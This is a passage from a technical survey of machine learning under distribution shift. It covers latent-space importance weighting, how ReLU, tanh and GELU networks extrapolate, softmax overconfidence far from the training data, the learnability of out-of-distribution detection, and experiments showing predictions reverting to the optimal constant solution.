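Shifts in irrelevant variables also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose all 100 coordinates shift by 0.3 but the answer depends on only one of them. The effective sample size is 0.012% of the actual sample size with weights computed from all 100 coordinates, and 91% with weights computed from the relevant one. Both sets of weights give the correct target risk for a predictor that uses only that coordinate.

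In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a method. They first train a network to compress each input into a latent representation, a short list of numbers that keeps what is useful for predicting the label. They then estimate the density ratio between the compressed training and target inputs, and use it to weight the compressed training data when they fit a predictor.

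Their bounds on the excess target error shrink as n^(−β/(2β+k)), where n is the sample size, k is the number of dimensions in which the weighting takes place, and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data in five dimensions and 2⁵² times as much (over four quadrillion) in 100 dimensions. This comparison is between upper bounds, and it assumes bounded ratios and a representation that loses nothing relevant. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had higher average accuracy than three versions that left out one or more of its parts.

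The weak point is the representation, which is learned from training labels and so can lose a feature that hardly mattered in training but matters a great deal on the target. Inputs with the same representation may then have different correct answers in the training and target data. This turns covariate shift into concept shift, which weighting inputs cannot correct. The representation can also keep a feature that predicts the label only in the training data, such as image quality in the prostate-scan example. Jiao and colleagues include the lost information as a separate term in their general bound, but measuring that term on real data would require labels from the target distribution.

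## Theory: what a trained network computes far from its data

Importance weights cannot help in a region where the training set has no examples. The network still returns an answer there, using a function fitted to data from elsewhere. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) calls extrapolation ill-posed in general, because the data do not determine which answer is right. The architecture and training procedure determine which of the many possible ways the function extends beyond the data, and for some common kinds of network we can work out which.

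### Two continuations of a sine curve

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sine curve fitted between −π and π. On that interval, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine is almost the same function, differing by 0.007 at the ends and much less in the middle. At 3π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose the n training outputs carry normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between two candidate functions over the training inputs. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure can promise to pick the right candidate with a probability above

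Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound covers cross-validation and every other method that uses only data from the interval. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the bound is 59%, little better than a coin toss. With 100,000 examples it is 99%, so it no longer rules out much.

The bound is also uninformative in the study's own sine experiment, which had no noise. Exact data can rule out this polynomial, but not every alternative. In 300 trials on sine data, cross-validation wrongly chose a polynomial encoding of the input over a periodic one 19% of the time, even though the candidates were distinguishable. Scoring the candidates on a strip just outside the training interval selected the periodic encoding every time, but that requires labelled data from the strip.

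The main experiment used a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function). After training on x between −π and π, the network had an error in that region of 0.3% of the average size of the target. Between π and 3π its error was 156%, worse than the 100% from always predicting zero. An identical network given (sin x, cos x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both regions.

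The recoding works because x and x + 2π give the same pair. The whole line wraps onto a circle, and the training interval already covers that circle. An input of 7 is treated the same as 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, which is well inside the training data, so the network only has to interpolate. But the recoding assumes that the function repeats every 2π, which the data don't establish. Here it also supplies the answer, since sin x is one of the two new inputs. The recoded network's predictions are off by 99.8% when scored against the polynomial.

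A pretrained model's predictions also depend on assumptions from its pretraining. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the raw sine with an error of 9%, but it also continued values of the polynomial as a sine. TabPFN, a model for tabular data, had an error of 226% on raw x and 0.1% on the recoded inputs, using the same weights.

Accuracy on familiar data does not reliably show whether the assumption is right. On a periodic task with several inputs, an encoding whose frequency was 10% too low had a lower error inside the training region than the exact encoding (0.004 against 0.008), but outside that region the error was about thirty times higher.

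Even a correct encoding may not be enough. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms, and linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 61% because it was not constrained to extrapolate in a straight line. The training data must also cover the recoded space. On the periodic task, this took about 4^d examples for d inputs, which would be about a million for ten.

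For most perceptual tasks nobody can write down an encoding like Kepler's, but partial knowledge can help a great deal. A tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from three hospitals scored an AUC of 0.998 on those hospitals and 0.754 on another one. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one.) The researchers knew that stains differ between laboratories, so they re-rendered every slide in one standard set of stain colours before training, which raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984.

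### How ReLU networks continue

The most studied case is the ReLU network. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, z), so it is zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. With one input and one hidden layer, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each unit contributes a line with one kink, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. The sum of these lines is straight between neighbouring kinks and everywhere beyond the outermost ones.

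With more inputs and layers, flat boundaries replace the kinks and divide the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the output is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray from the origin that leaves one cannot re-enter it. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in its last region, where a single affine function gives the output.

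If a network fitted to x² on [−3, 3] has its last kink at x = 2.5, and its final piece passes through (2.5, 6.25) and (3, 9), that piece has a slope of 5.5. The network then predicts 9 + 7 × 5.5 = 47.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and 542.5 at x = 100, where the true value is 10,000. More data inside the interval would move the slope towards 6, the slope of the true curve at x = 3, but would raise the prediction at x = 10 only to 51. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve hidden units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error on the interval fell from 0.40 to 0.05, mostly through better placement of the kinks, since the network could have no more than twelve kinks however much data was used.

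The geometry guarantees only that the network becomes linear eventually. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that in practice this happens almost as soon as an input leaves the training range. Straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their networks' predictions there. They also proved that along any ray the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitesimal steps, but they observed the same behaviour in experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates.

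Linear extrapolation is correct when the target is linear and the training data determine its slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear target everywhere if the support of the training distribution covers all directions from the origin. The extrapolation error was much larger when they held one input constant in training or restricted some inputs to one sign. Photographs that show camels only in deserts have the same kind of gap, because some combinations of features never occur.

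Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that networks with tanh or sigmoid units instead approach a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity. The constant depends on the fitted weights and need not be near the output at the edge of the training data. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, the sigmoid network trained on x² levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training output exceeded 9.

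GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. Fitting x² usually takes some units that are nearly linear for large positive x and others that are nearly linear for large negative x, so the network usually doesn't level off on either side. The outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit in both directions. One of these networks predicted 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

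Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to make the continuation more flexible by combining subnetworks of different depths. Beyond the training range, this reduced the mean squared error from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh curve. Changing the architecture can thus replace one set of assumptions with another that suits different targets.

### Softmax confidence along a ray

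In a ReLU classifier, the logits continue in straight lines far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if we multiply almost any input x by a growing number α, the softmax confidence of some class tends to 1.

The proof uses the fact that once αx is in its last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The lead of the class with the largest v_k · x therefore grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 1 without any added evidence about the class. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.1 per unit of α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100.

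The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k in any region, since the scores of two such classes could stay tied however far the input moves from the data. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The condition fails wherever the network's output is constant, for instance where every unit in some layer is switched off.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only postpones the effect. If the constant is 10, α must be ten times larger to produce the same confidence. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would accept these inputs. Combining networks does not solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several standard uncertainty measures computed from multiple ReLU classifiers also approach fixed values as inputs move farther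 from the training data.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes its logits from distances to the training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from all the training points. All the logits then approach zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. The theorem even says how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. Every class probability is within δ of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

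(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kδ))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond about 2.6. This proves that a classifier can become uncertain far from its data, but the distance is between raw inputs, so two photographs of the same object can be far apart pixel by pixel if the object has moved slightly. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of proving a similar result for a class of neural networks.

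### Inputs in a bounded box

The high-confidence theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit. Digital images can't be, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a large enough α takes any image that isn't completely black out of that range. Language models take text from a finite vocabulary, which also rules out such scaling. Sensor readings and laboratory measurements fit the assumption better, though they have physical limits too.

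To test how much the limit matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by α until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour photographs. After they brought the scaled images back into the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images can therefore produce the same overconfidence, even though the theorem does not apply to them directly.

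Their remedy was to add noise images to the training set and penalise confident predictions on them. In the stronger version, each training step first searches near a noise image for the image that gives the highest confidence, then penalises confidence on that image. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise from 82% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On noise that an optimiser had altered to raise confidence, it fell from 100% to 11%. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall. But average confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other classes, stayed at 76%. The retrained networks were also still piecewise affine, so by the theorem a large enough α could still make them confident.

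In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues changed the output layer instead. They added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of squared features. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α and the extra logit grows in proportion to α², so the extra logit must eventually become the largest. How far out this happens depends on the weights. If the leading ordinary logit is 0.1α, the other is zero and the extra logit is 0.001α², the extra logit equals the leading one at α = 100. At α = 50 the classifier still gives a known class 92% probability. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on a separate set of OOD examples, to make it useful nearer the training data.

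Another approach keeps the architecture but replaces each fitted weight with a probability distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that approximate normal distributions over the weights prevent arbitrarily high confidence, even when only the last layer has them. With two classes, the average lead of one logit over the other still grows in proportion to α, but so does its standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are equal, the averaged confidence tends to about 84%, which is well below certainty but also well above the 50% that would indicate ignorance.

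Another approach is to estimate how densely the training examples fill the network's feature space and to report little evidence where they are sparse. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, relies on a theorem that this evidence tends to zero along almost every ray. The theorem assumes that the linear parts of the features are linearly independent in every region. This assumption fails if any feature is switched off throughout a region or if there are more features than input dimensions, and both are common in neural networks.

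### Predictions as sums over training examples

The RBF network builds its output from similarities to training points. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that other networks can be written in a related way. A small training step with learning rate η changes the prediction at a new input x by approximately

−η Σ L′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ),  where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

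L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on example i, and ∇f contains the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter. The kernel K is large when the same parameters affect the predictions at both inputs. Summing the steps shows that the final prediction is the untrained network's prediction plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples.

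Similarity in this sense can grow with distance, so a network's predictions do not necessarily degrade as inputs move away from the data, though Domingos suggests such degradation as an explanation for brittleness. For the model f(x) = wx, the kernel is K(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, so a training example at 2 has a similarity of 6 to an input at 3 and of 200 to an input at 100. This growth allows the fitted line to continue beyond the data. In an RBF network with fixed centres, by contrast, K shrinks to zero far from the data and the prediction returns to its starting value. Domingos also points out that peaks of a sine wave can be close neighbours in gradient space however far apart they are along the x-axis.

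The account has limits as a tool for prediction. The weights in the sum depend on x as well as on the training examples, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine, and K changes during training. Calculating the weights for a new input requires following the whole training run. Domingos's proof also assumes vanishingly small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual training methods, with an error proportional to the learning rate, but its smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. Guo, He and Morel also trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and plotted its gradients. The gradients for these digits formed separate clusters, but those for the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not, even for the 7s, which resemble 1s.

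In infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, which makes it possible to prove how the networks behave far from their training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size separately for each input. Without it, the kernel of a wide ReLU network grows with the size of the input, and for some training sets the prediction, averaged over random initial weights, grows without limit. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps both the kernel and this average prediction bounded. In experiments with finite networks of two 128-unit layers, the network without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised versions levelled off.

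The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a normalised network can have parameters that minimise the training loss and still give unbounded outputs. Nor does a bounded output have to be accurate or cautious. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation keeps logits bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1, but a bounded lead of 10 still gives 99.995%. (Batch normalisation gives no such bound, because it rescales with averages taken from the training data.)

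Most current language models contain normalised layers, so unlimited linear growth describes their outputs poorly. Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks without normalisation. They note that many other networks drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises average training loss without using the input.

### A criterion for exact extrapolation

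In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues argued that a model extrapolates exactly only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, so that each part and operation of the process has a counterpart in the model. The model class must therefore contain the true function, and the training data must be enough to identify it.

A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| correctly to any distance if its training interval includes the corner at zero, because |x| consists of two straight lines and the network can learn both. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven. No finite ReLU network can represent x² or the sine curve over the whole real line.

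The criterion applies separately to each quantity that a system computes. A Hamiltonian neural network, for example, learns a physical system's energy function and then computes the motion from the equations of mechanics. Rocha and colleagues point out that such a model conserves energy exactly because the equations enforce it, but that the predicted path depends on the learned energy function and can be wrong.

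Much useful extrapolation does not meet this standard. TimesFM continued a sine wave with a 9% error, and the stain-corrected tumour classifier did well at a new hospital, although neither model plausibly contains an exact copy of the process that generated its data. A sigmoid network can also stay close to a target that levels off, even if it has learned nothing about the region where the target levels off. Checking whether a model meets the standard requires knowing the true process, which is feasible for planetary orbits but hardly feasible for photographs of tumours.

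Rocha and colleagues also used a synthetic wave pattern to test how well models can estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. For 56.3% of the distant test inputs, the training data and the correct family of rules together determined the answer, and a model that recovered the exact rule could identify those inputs. Ensembles of neural networks made confident but wrong predictions on them, while measures based on distance from the training data ranked them as the most uncertain.

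## Theory: when unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

A developer who cannot make an estimator accurate far from its training data can still try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and have the system abstain, that is, defer to a person or a safe fallback instead of predicting. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold. Its designer usually has many examples from the training distribution but none of the inputs the detector is meant to catch.

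### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a share π of the inputs the estimator receives in use comes from another distribution r, and the rest from p. The target distribution is then q = (1 − π)p + πr. The developer knows neither r nor π, and the detector has to classify each input on its own.

A detector's recall is the share of inputs from r that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of inputs from p that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Developers can set the false positive rate to 5% by choosing the threshold that 5% of held-out examples from p exceed. Measuring recall requires examples from r.

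The AUROC, the same measure as the tumour classifier's AUC, is here the chance that a random input from r scores above a random input from p. It equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Density and the likelihood ratio

Flagging inputs where p(x) is low is an obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not always the best one. Suppose training inputs follow p = N(0,1) and unfamiliar inputs follow r = N(2,1). At a false positive rate of 5%, a density threshold flags inputs below −1.96 or above 1.96, with a recall of 52%. Half of its false alarms come from the left tail, where unfamiliar inputs almost never fall. A detector that flags only inputs above 1.645 has the same false positive rate and a recall of 64%. Its AUROC is 0.92, against 0.86 for the density threshold.

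The better detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio r(x)/p(x), which here is exp(2x − 2). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score has a higher recall at the same false positive rate. The importance weight q(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π r(x)/p(x) increases with this ratio, so it ranks inputs in the same order. But computing the ratio requires knowing r. If the unfamiliar inputs come from N(−2,1) instead, the detector built for N(2,1) detects only about 0.01% of them, while the density threshold still detects 52%.

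An input with low density under p is an outlier, but it may still have come from p. Inputs from another source can also have high density under p. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the example of a distribution r with the same mean as p and a much smaller spread. If r's standard deviation is 0.1, the density score has an AUROC of 0.06, so reversing the score would separate the two distributions far better. Zhang and Wischik think something similar happened when generative models fitted to CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers.

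Density also depends on how we encode the inputs. Suppose a program stores eˣ instead of x. Under N(0,1), the density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.24 at x = −1. After the recoding, the densities of these inputs are 0.40 and 0.66, because the recoding compresses the line around x = −1. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data a detector should classify inputs the same way after any reversible recoding. They show that density thresholds do not meet this requirement, even with a perfect model of p. The likelihood ratio does, since recoding divides r(x) and p(x) by the same factor.

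### Typical inputs in many dimensions

In many dimensions, samples from p may almost never fall near its densest point. With 100 independent N(0,1) coordinates, for example, the density is highest at the centre and falls with distance s as exp(−s²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at distance s grows as s⁹⁹. The probability that a sample lands in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at a distance of about 10. About 99.5% of samples lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, and only about one in 10¹⁵ lies within 5 of it. Yet the density at the centre is e⁵⁰ times the density at distance 10, so a density threshold would never flag an input at the centre.

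*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs when their log density is too far from its training average in either direction. In the 100-dimensional example, this test accepts inputs in a shell at a distance of about 10 from the centre and rejects the centre itself. It can't detect a source whose inputs all lie in the shell, such as one that always produces the point (10, 0, …, 0).

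In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider the choice of this region arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. All heads is therefore untypical, although it is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, and the replaced sequence now counts as OOD. Most people would still find all heads more suspicious, which is a judgement about r that they presumably make because they can imagine a two-headed coin.

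Zhang and colleagues attribute the house-number result to errors in the fitted models. Suppose p spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a fitted model moves 1% of it to 10,000 images that p never produces. The model then gives each of those a probability of 1 in a million and each genuine image 0.99 in a million, so a density score ranks every impossible image as more familiar than any genuine one. Yet the average log probability of held-out images falls by only 0.01, and 99% of the model's samples are still genuine. This explanation assumes that the true CIFAR-10 distribution never produces a house number, an assumption Zhang and colleagues call untestable.

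They also prove that perfect knowledge of p is not enough to detect every other distribution. If different inputs can share a score, then some r other than p gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Such an r has the same distribution of scores as p but a different distribution of inputs. For example, if p is a round two-dimensional normal distribution scored by density, every sample can be moved onto one diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Each sample keeps its score, so the score cannot distinguish the new distribution from p. A different score could, but it would fail against some other distribution.

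### When detection is learnable

Any guarantee therefore has to restrict which distributions can occur. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, fix a collection of allowed pairs (p, r) and a class of detectors. The learner sees n examples from p and returns a detector. In the simplest case, where familiar inputs all belong to one class, the detector's risk is

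(1 − π) × false positive rate + π × miss rate

where the miss rate is one minus the recall. Detection is learnable if some learner's expected risk approaches the lowest in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair and every π.

Examples from p carry no information about π, so a successful learner must return a single detector that is nearly best for every value of π. This is possible only if the lowest possible risk equals (1 − π) times the lowest possible false positive rate plus π times the lowest possible miss rate, even if different detectors achieve those two minimums.

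The bell curves N(0,1) and N(2,1) violate the condition. Never raising an alarm gives no false positives and always raising one gives no misses, so the weighted sum of the minimum error rates is zero. But if half of all inputs come from r, the best threshold is x = 1, and its risk is 16%. If 1% do, the best threshold is 3.3, with a risk of about 1%. Using 3.3 when the share is one half gives a risk of 45%. More training data would not help, because they look the same whatever the share. Fang and colleagues prove that every learner fails in this way if any allowed pair has overlapping distributions and the class has detectors that bring each error rate to zero separately.

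The AUROC does not depend on π, but overlap causes a similar problem when r can vary. The best AUROC is 0.92 against either N(2,1) or N(−2,1), but achieving it requires ranking inputs in opposite orders for the two. The best AUROC against an equal mixture of them is 0.86, so no single score can reach 0.92 against both.

If p and r have disjoint supports, a perfect detector exists, namely one that flags everything outside the support of p. The learner still has to find it from a finite sample. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a class of detectors with finite VC dimension is not enough if every disjoint pair is allowed. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite one is enough for learning.) They also identify restricted settings in which detection is learnable:

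- There are finitely many possible inputs, the supports are disjoint, and the class contains almost every possible detector. Digital images satisfy the first requirement, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this guarantee has no practical use for them.
- There are finitely many possible training distributions in a bounded input space, and for each of them one detector is nearly best against every r that might accompany it.
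- An equal mixture of p and r has a density between 1/b and b over a region of finite size, and the class has finite dimension and contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair. This rules out thinly covered parts of p's support, as well as an r concentrated in a tiny gap.
- The supports lie at least some fixed distance apart in a closed and bounded input space. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples can then learn the task.

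Fang and colleagues leave open when a learner can detect OOD inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Practical detectors often do better than these results might suggest. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) attributes part of the pessimism to the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, where a single sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every allowed pair. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner can draw as many examples as p requires, provided it eventually stops.

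Garov and Chaudhuri build most of their learners on one cautious procedure. It considers every allowed pair (p, r) in which the support of p contains all the training examples, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of r in all of these pairs. If the assumptions about the allowed pairs are true, recall is 100%, so the only possible errors are false positives. The learner can estimate their rate from further examples of p and stop when it is low enough.

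| Assumption about p and r | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the support of p has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and p or r has a smooth density | Yes | If the support of p has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and the support of p is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
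| Disjoint supports, and p has a density and a convex support | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If disjoint supports are the only assumption, the procedure accepts only the training examples, because r could put all its probability on any other point. Other learners also fail. Let p be uniform on [0,1], except that it may have a gap one millionth wide, with the missing probability moved elsewhere. With 10,000 training examples, there is a 99% chance that the sample does not show whether the gap exists. If it does exist, r can put all its probability on a single point inside it. A learner that accepts the whole interval then misses every OOD input, and one that guards against a gap anywhere must reject most of the interval. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) for all disjoint pairs. For π = 10% this is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk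 of never flagging an input. Their result holds without a limit on VC dimension, so a richer class of detectors would not help.

A known minimum distance τ between the support of p and unfamiliar inputs changes this, because every input within τ of a training example is then safe to accept. The false positive rate falls as the balls of radius τ around the training examples cover more of the support. The proof divides the support into small cubes and bounds the sample size needed to reach cubes holding nearly all of p's probability. In d dimensions it uses up to (2√d R/τ)ᵈ cubes, where R is the maximum diameter of the support. If R is ten times τ, that is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. These are upper limits, and real data may occupy far fewer cubes. If R is unknown, no fixed sample size is enough for every p, since p could be spread over any number of separate regions.

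Smooth densities have a similar effect. The exact condition is Hölder continuity, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, with C and γ known in advance. If r has such a density, the density is zero at every training example and at most Csᵞ at distance s from a training example, so small balls around the training examples contain few OOD inputs. If p has the smooth density instead, that density must be small near the support of r. The learner can then reject regions with few training examples while still accepting most familiar inputs.

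When the support of p is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the procedure can accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region containing them all. This fails if the support is a disc with nearly all the probability on the rim, because samples from the rim form a polygon and new points on the rim fall outside it. If p has a density, the rim has probability zero, and with enough examples the hull contains nearly all of the probability. The number of examples needed depends on how close to the rim the probability lies, and no single number is enough for every such p.

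Non-uniform learnability guarantees little to a developer with a fixed dataset, though held-out examples would reveal a high false positive rate. No amount of data from p can confirm the value of τ. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their theory generally falls short of explaining how well practical detectors perform. They suspect an average-case theory would be more favourable, since nobody chooses benchmark distributions to defeat a particular detector.

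### The assumptions behind practical detectors

The theorems imply that a detector relies on some assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects detection with the older problem of learning from positive examples alone, in which a learner is given only members of a set and must infer what else belongs to it. The examples do not determine where the set ends, so the learner needs some other basis for drawing the boundary.

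Zhang and Wischik interpret many practical detectors as likelihood ratios with a stand-in for the unknown r. A density threshold uses a constant, as if OOD inputs were spread evenly over the input space. Other detectors use a large general collection of images, or a distribution derived from a file compressor, which gives simple images higher probability. A classifier's uncertainty, which Li and colleagues criticise as a signal, corresponds to using a version of p with extra weight on inputs whose class probabilities are evenly spread. Detectors that measure distance in a network's internal representation rely on a gap like τ in that representation, so they cannot separate two inputs that the network represents identically, however different the inputs are.

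Unlabelled inputs collected during use could supply some of the missing information, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest estimating π from a batch of them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without labels, detectors that recalibrate themselves on such data cannot in general distinguish a drift in familiar inputs from contamination by OOD ones. For example, the alarm rate of the detector that flags everything above 1.645 doubles from 5% to 10% if the mean of the familiar inputs drifts from 0 to 0.36, but also if about 8.5% of inputs start to come from N(2,1). Raising the threshold would restore the intended false positive rate after a drift, but after contamination it would let more OOD inputs through.

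## Experiments: how predictions change as inputs move away from the training data

The proofs about ReLU networks cover inputs that move along a ray. Photographs usually become unfamiliar in other ways, such as blur, rotation or a change of artistic style, so experiments are needed to show whether a network's predictions then become more or less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually moved towards the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input.

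### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The optimal constant depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the proportion of each class in the training set, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes would give each a probability of 10%. For squared error, it is the average training answer. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a mean and a spread using the Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss, for which the optimal constant is the mean and spread of all the training answers. A network that estimates age from a face would then predict the average age in its training set, with a wide margin of error.

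Seven of the datasets contained images and one contained product reviews. The shifts included added noise, sketches of objects that the network had been trained to recognize in photographs, new varieties of a known class, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure the size of a shift, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The OOD score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

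As the score rose, the predictions moved closer on average to the optimal constant with all three losses. Logits near zero give nearly equal class probabilities, but shrinking outputs alone would not explain why the networks that predicted a spread gave a larger one on shifted inputs.

The score measures how easily the test inputs can be distinguished from the training inputs, which does not always match how hard they are for the network. A test set containing only the red cars from a varied training set would get a high score, although the network would probably classify them well. There is also less evidence for transformers than for convolutional networks. The only transformer in the main experiments was a small language model that classified the reviews, and its shifted test set contained only reviews that it had misclassified. Incorrect predictions often have low confidence, so this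 selection may explain some of the movement towards the constant.

### Why features shrink and biases remain

Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a vector that does not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that trained weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and that the features of inputs similar to the training data lie largely along those directions. The features of inputs unlike the training data more often point in other directions.

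Suppose a unit has weights (3, 0). Features of (2, 0) give 3 × 2 = 6, while features of (0.2, 1.99), which are equally long but point in another direction, give 0.6. As a two-class logit, 6 corresponds to 99.8% confidence and 0.6 to 65%. In a deep network, the loss of signal compounds from layer to layer, and the biases increasingly determine the output. The researchers calculated their networks' output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant. They saw similar trends with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither.

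Their theory explains part of this for homogeneous ReLU networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The proof covers two-class problems, inputs of length at most 1 and training in infinitesimal steps. Earlier work had shown that such training favours small weights that still classify every example with a margin. In deep, wide networks this makes each weight matrix almost rank one, so it passes on almost nothing but one direction of its input. If the features of unfamiliar inputs are small on average along that direction at any layer, the final output is small too. The measurements support the hypothesis that these features are small along that direction, but the theorem does not prove it.

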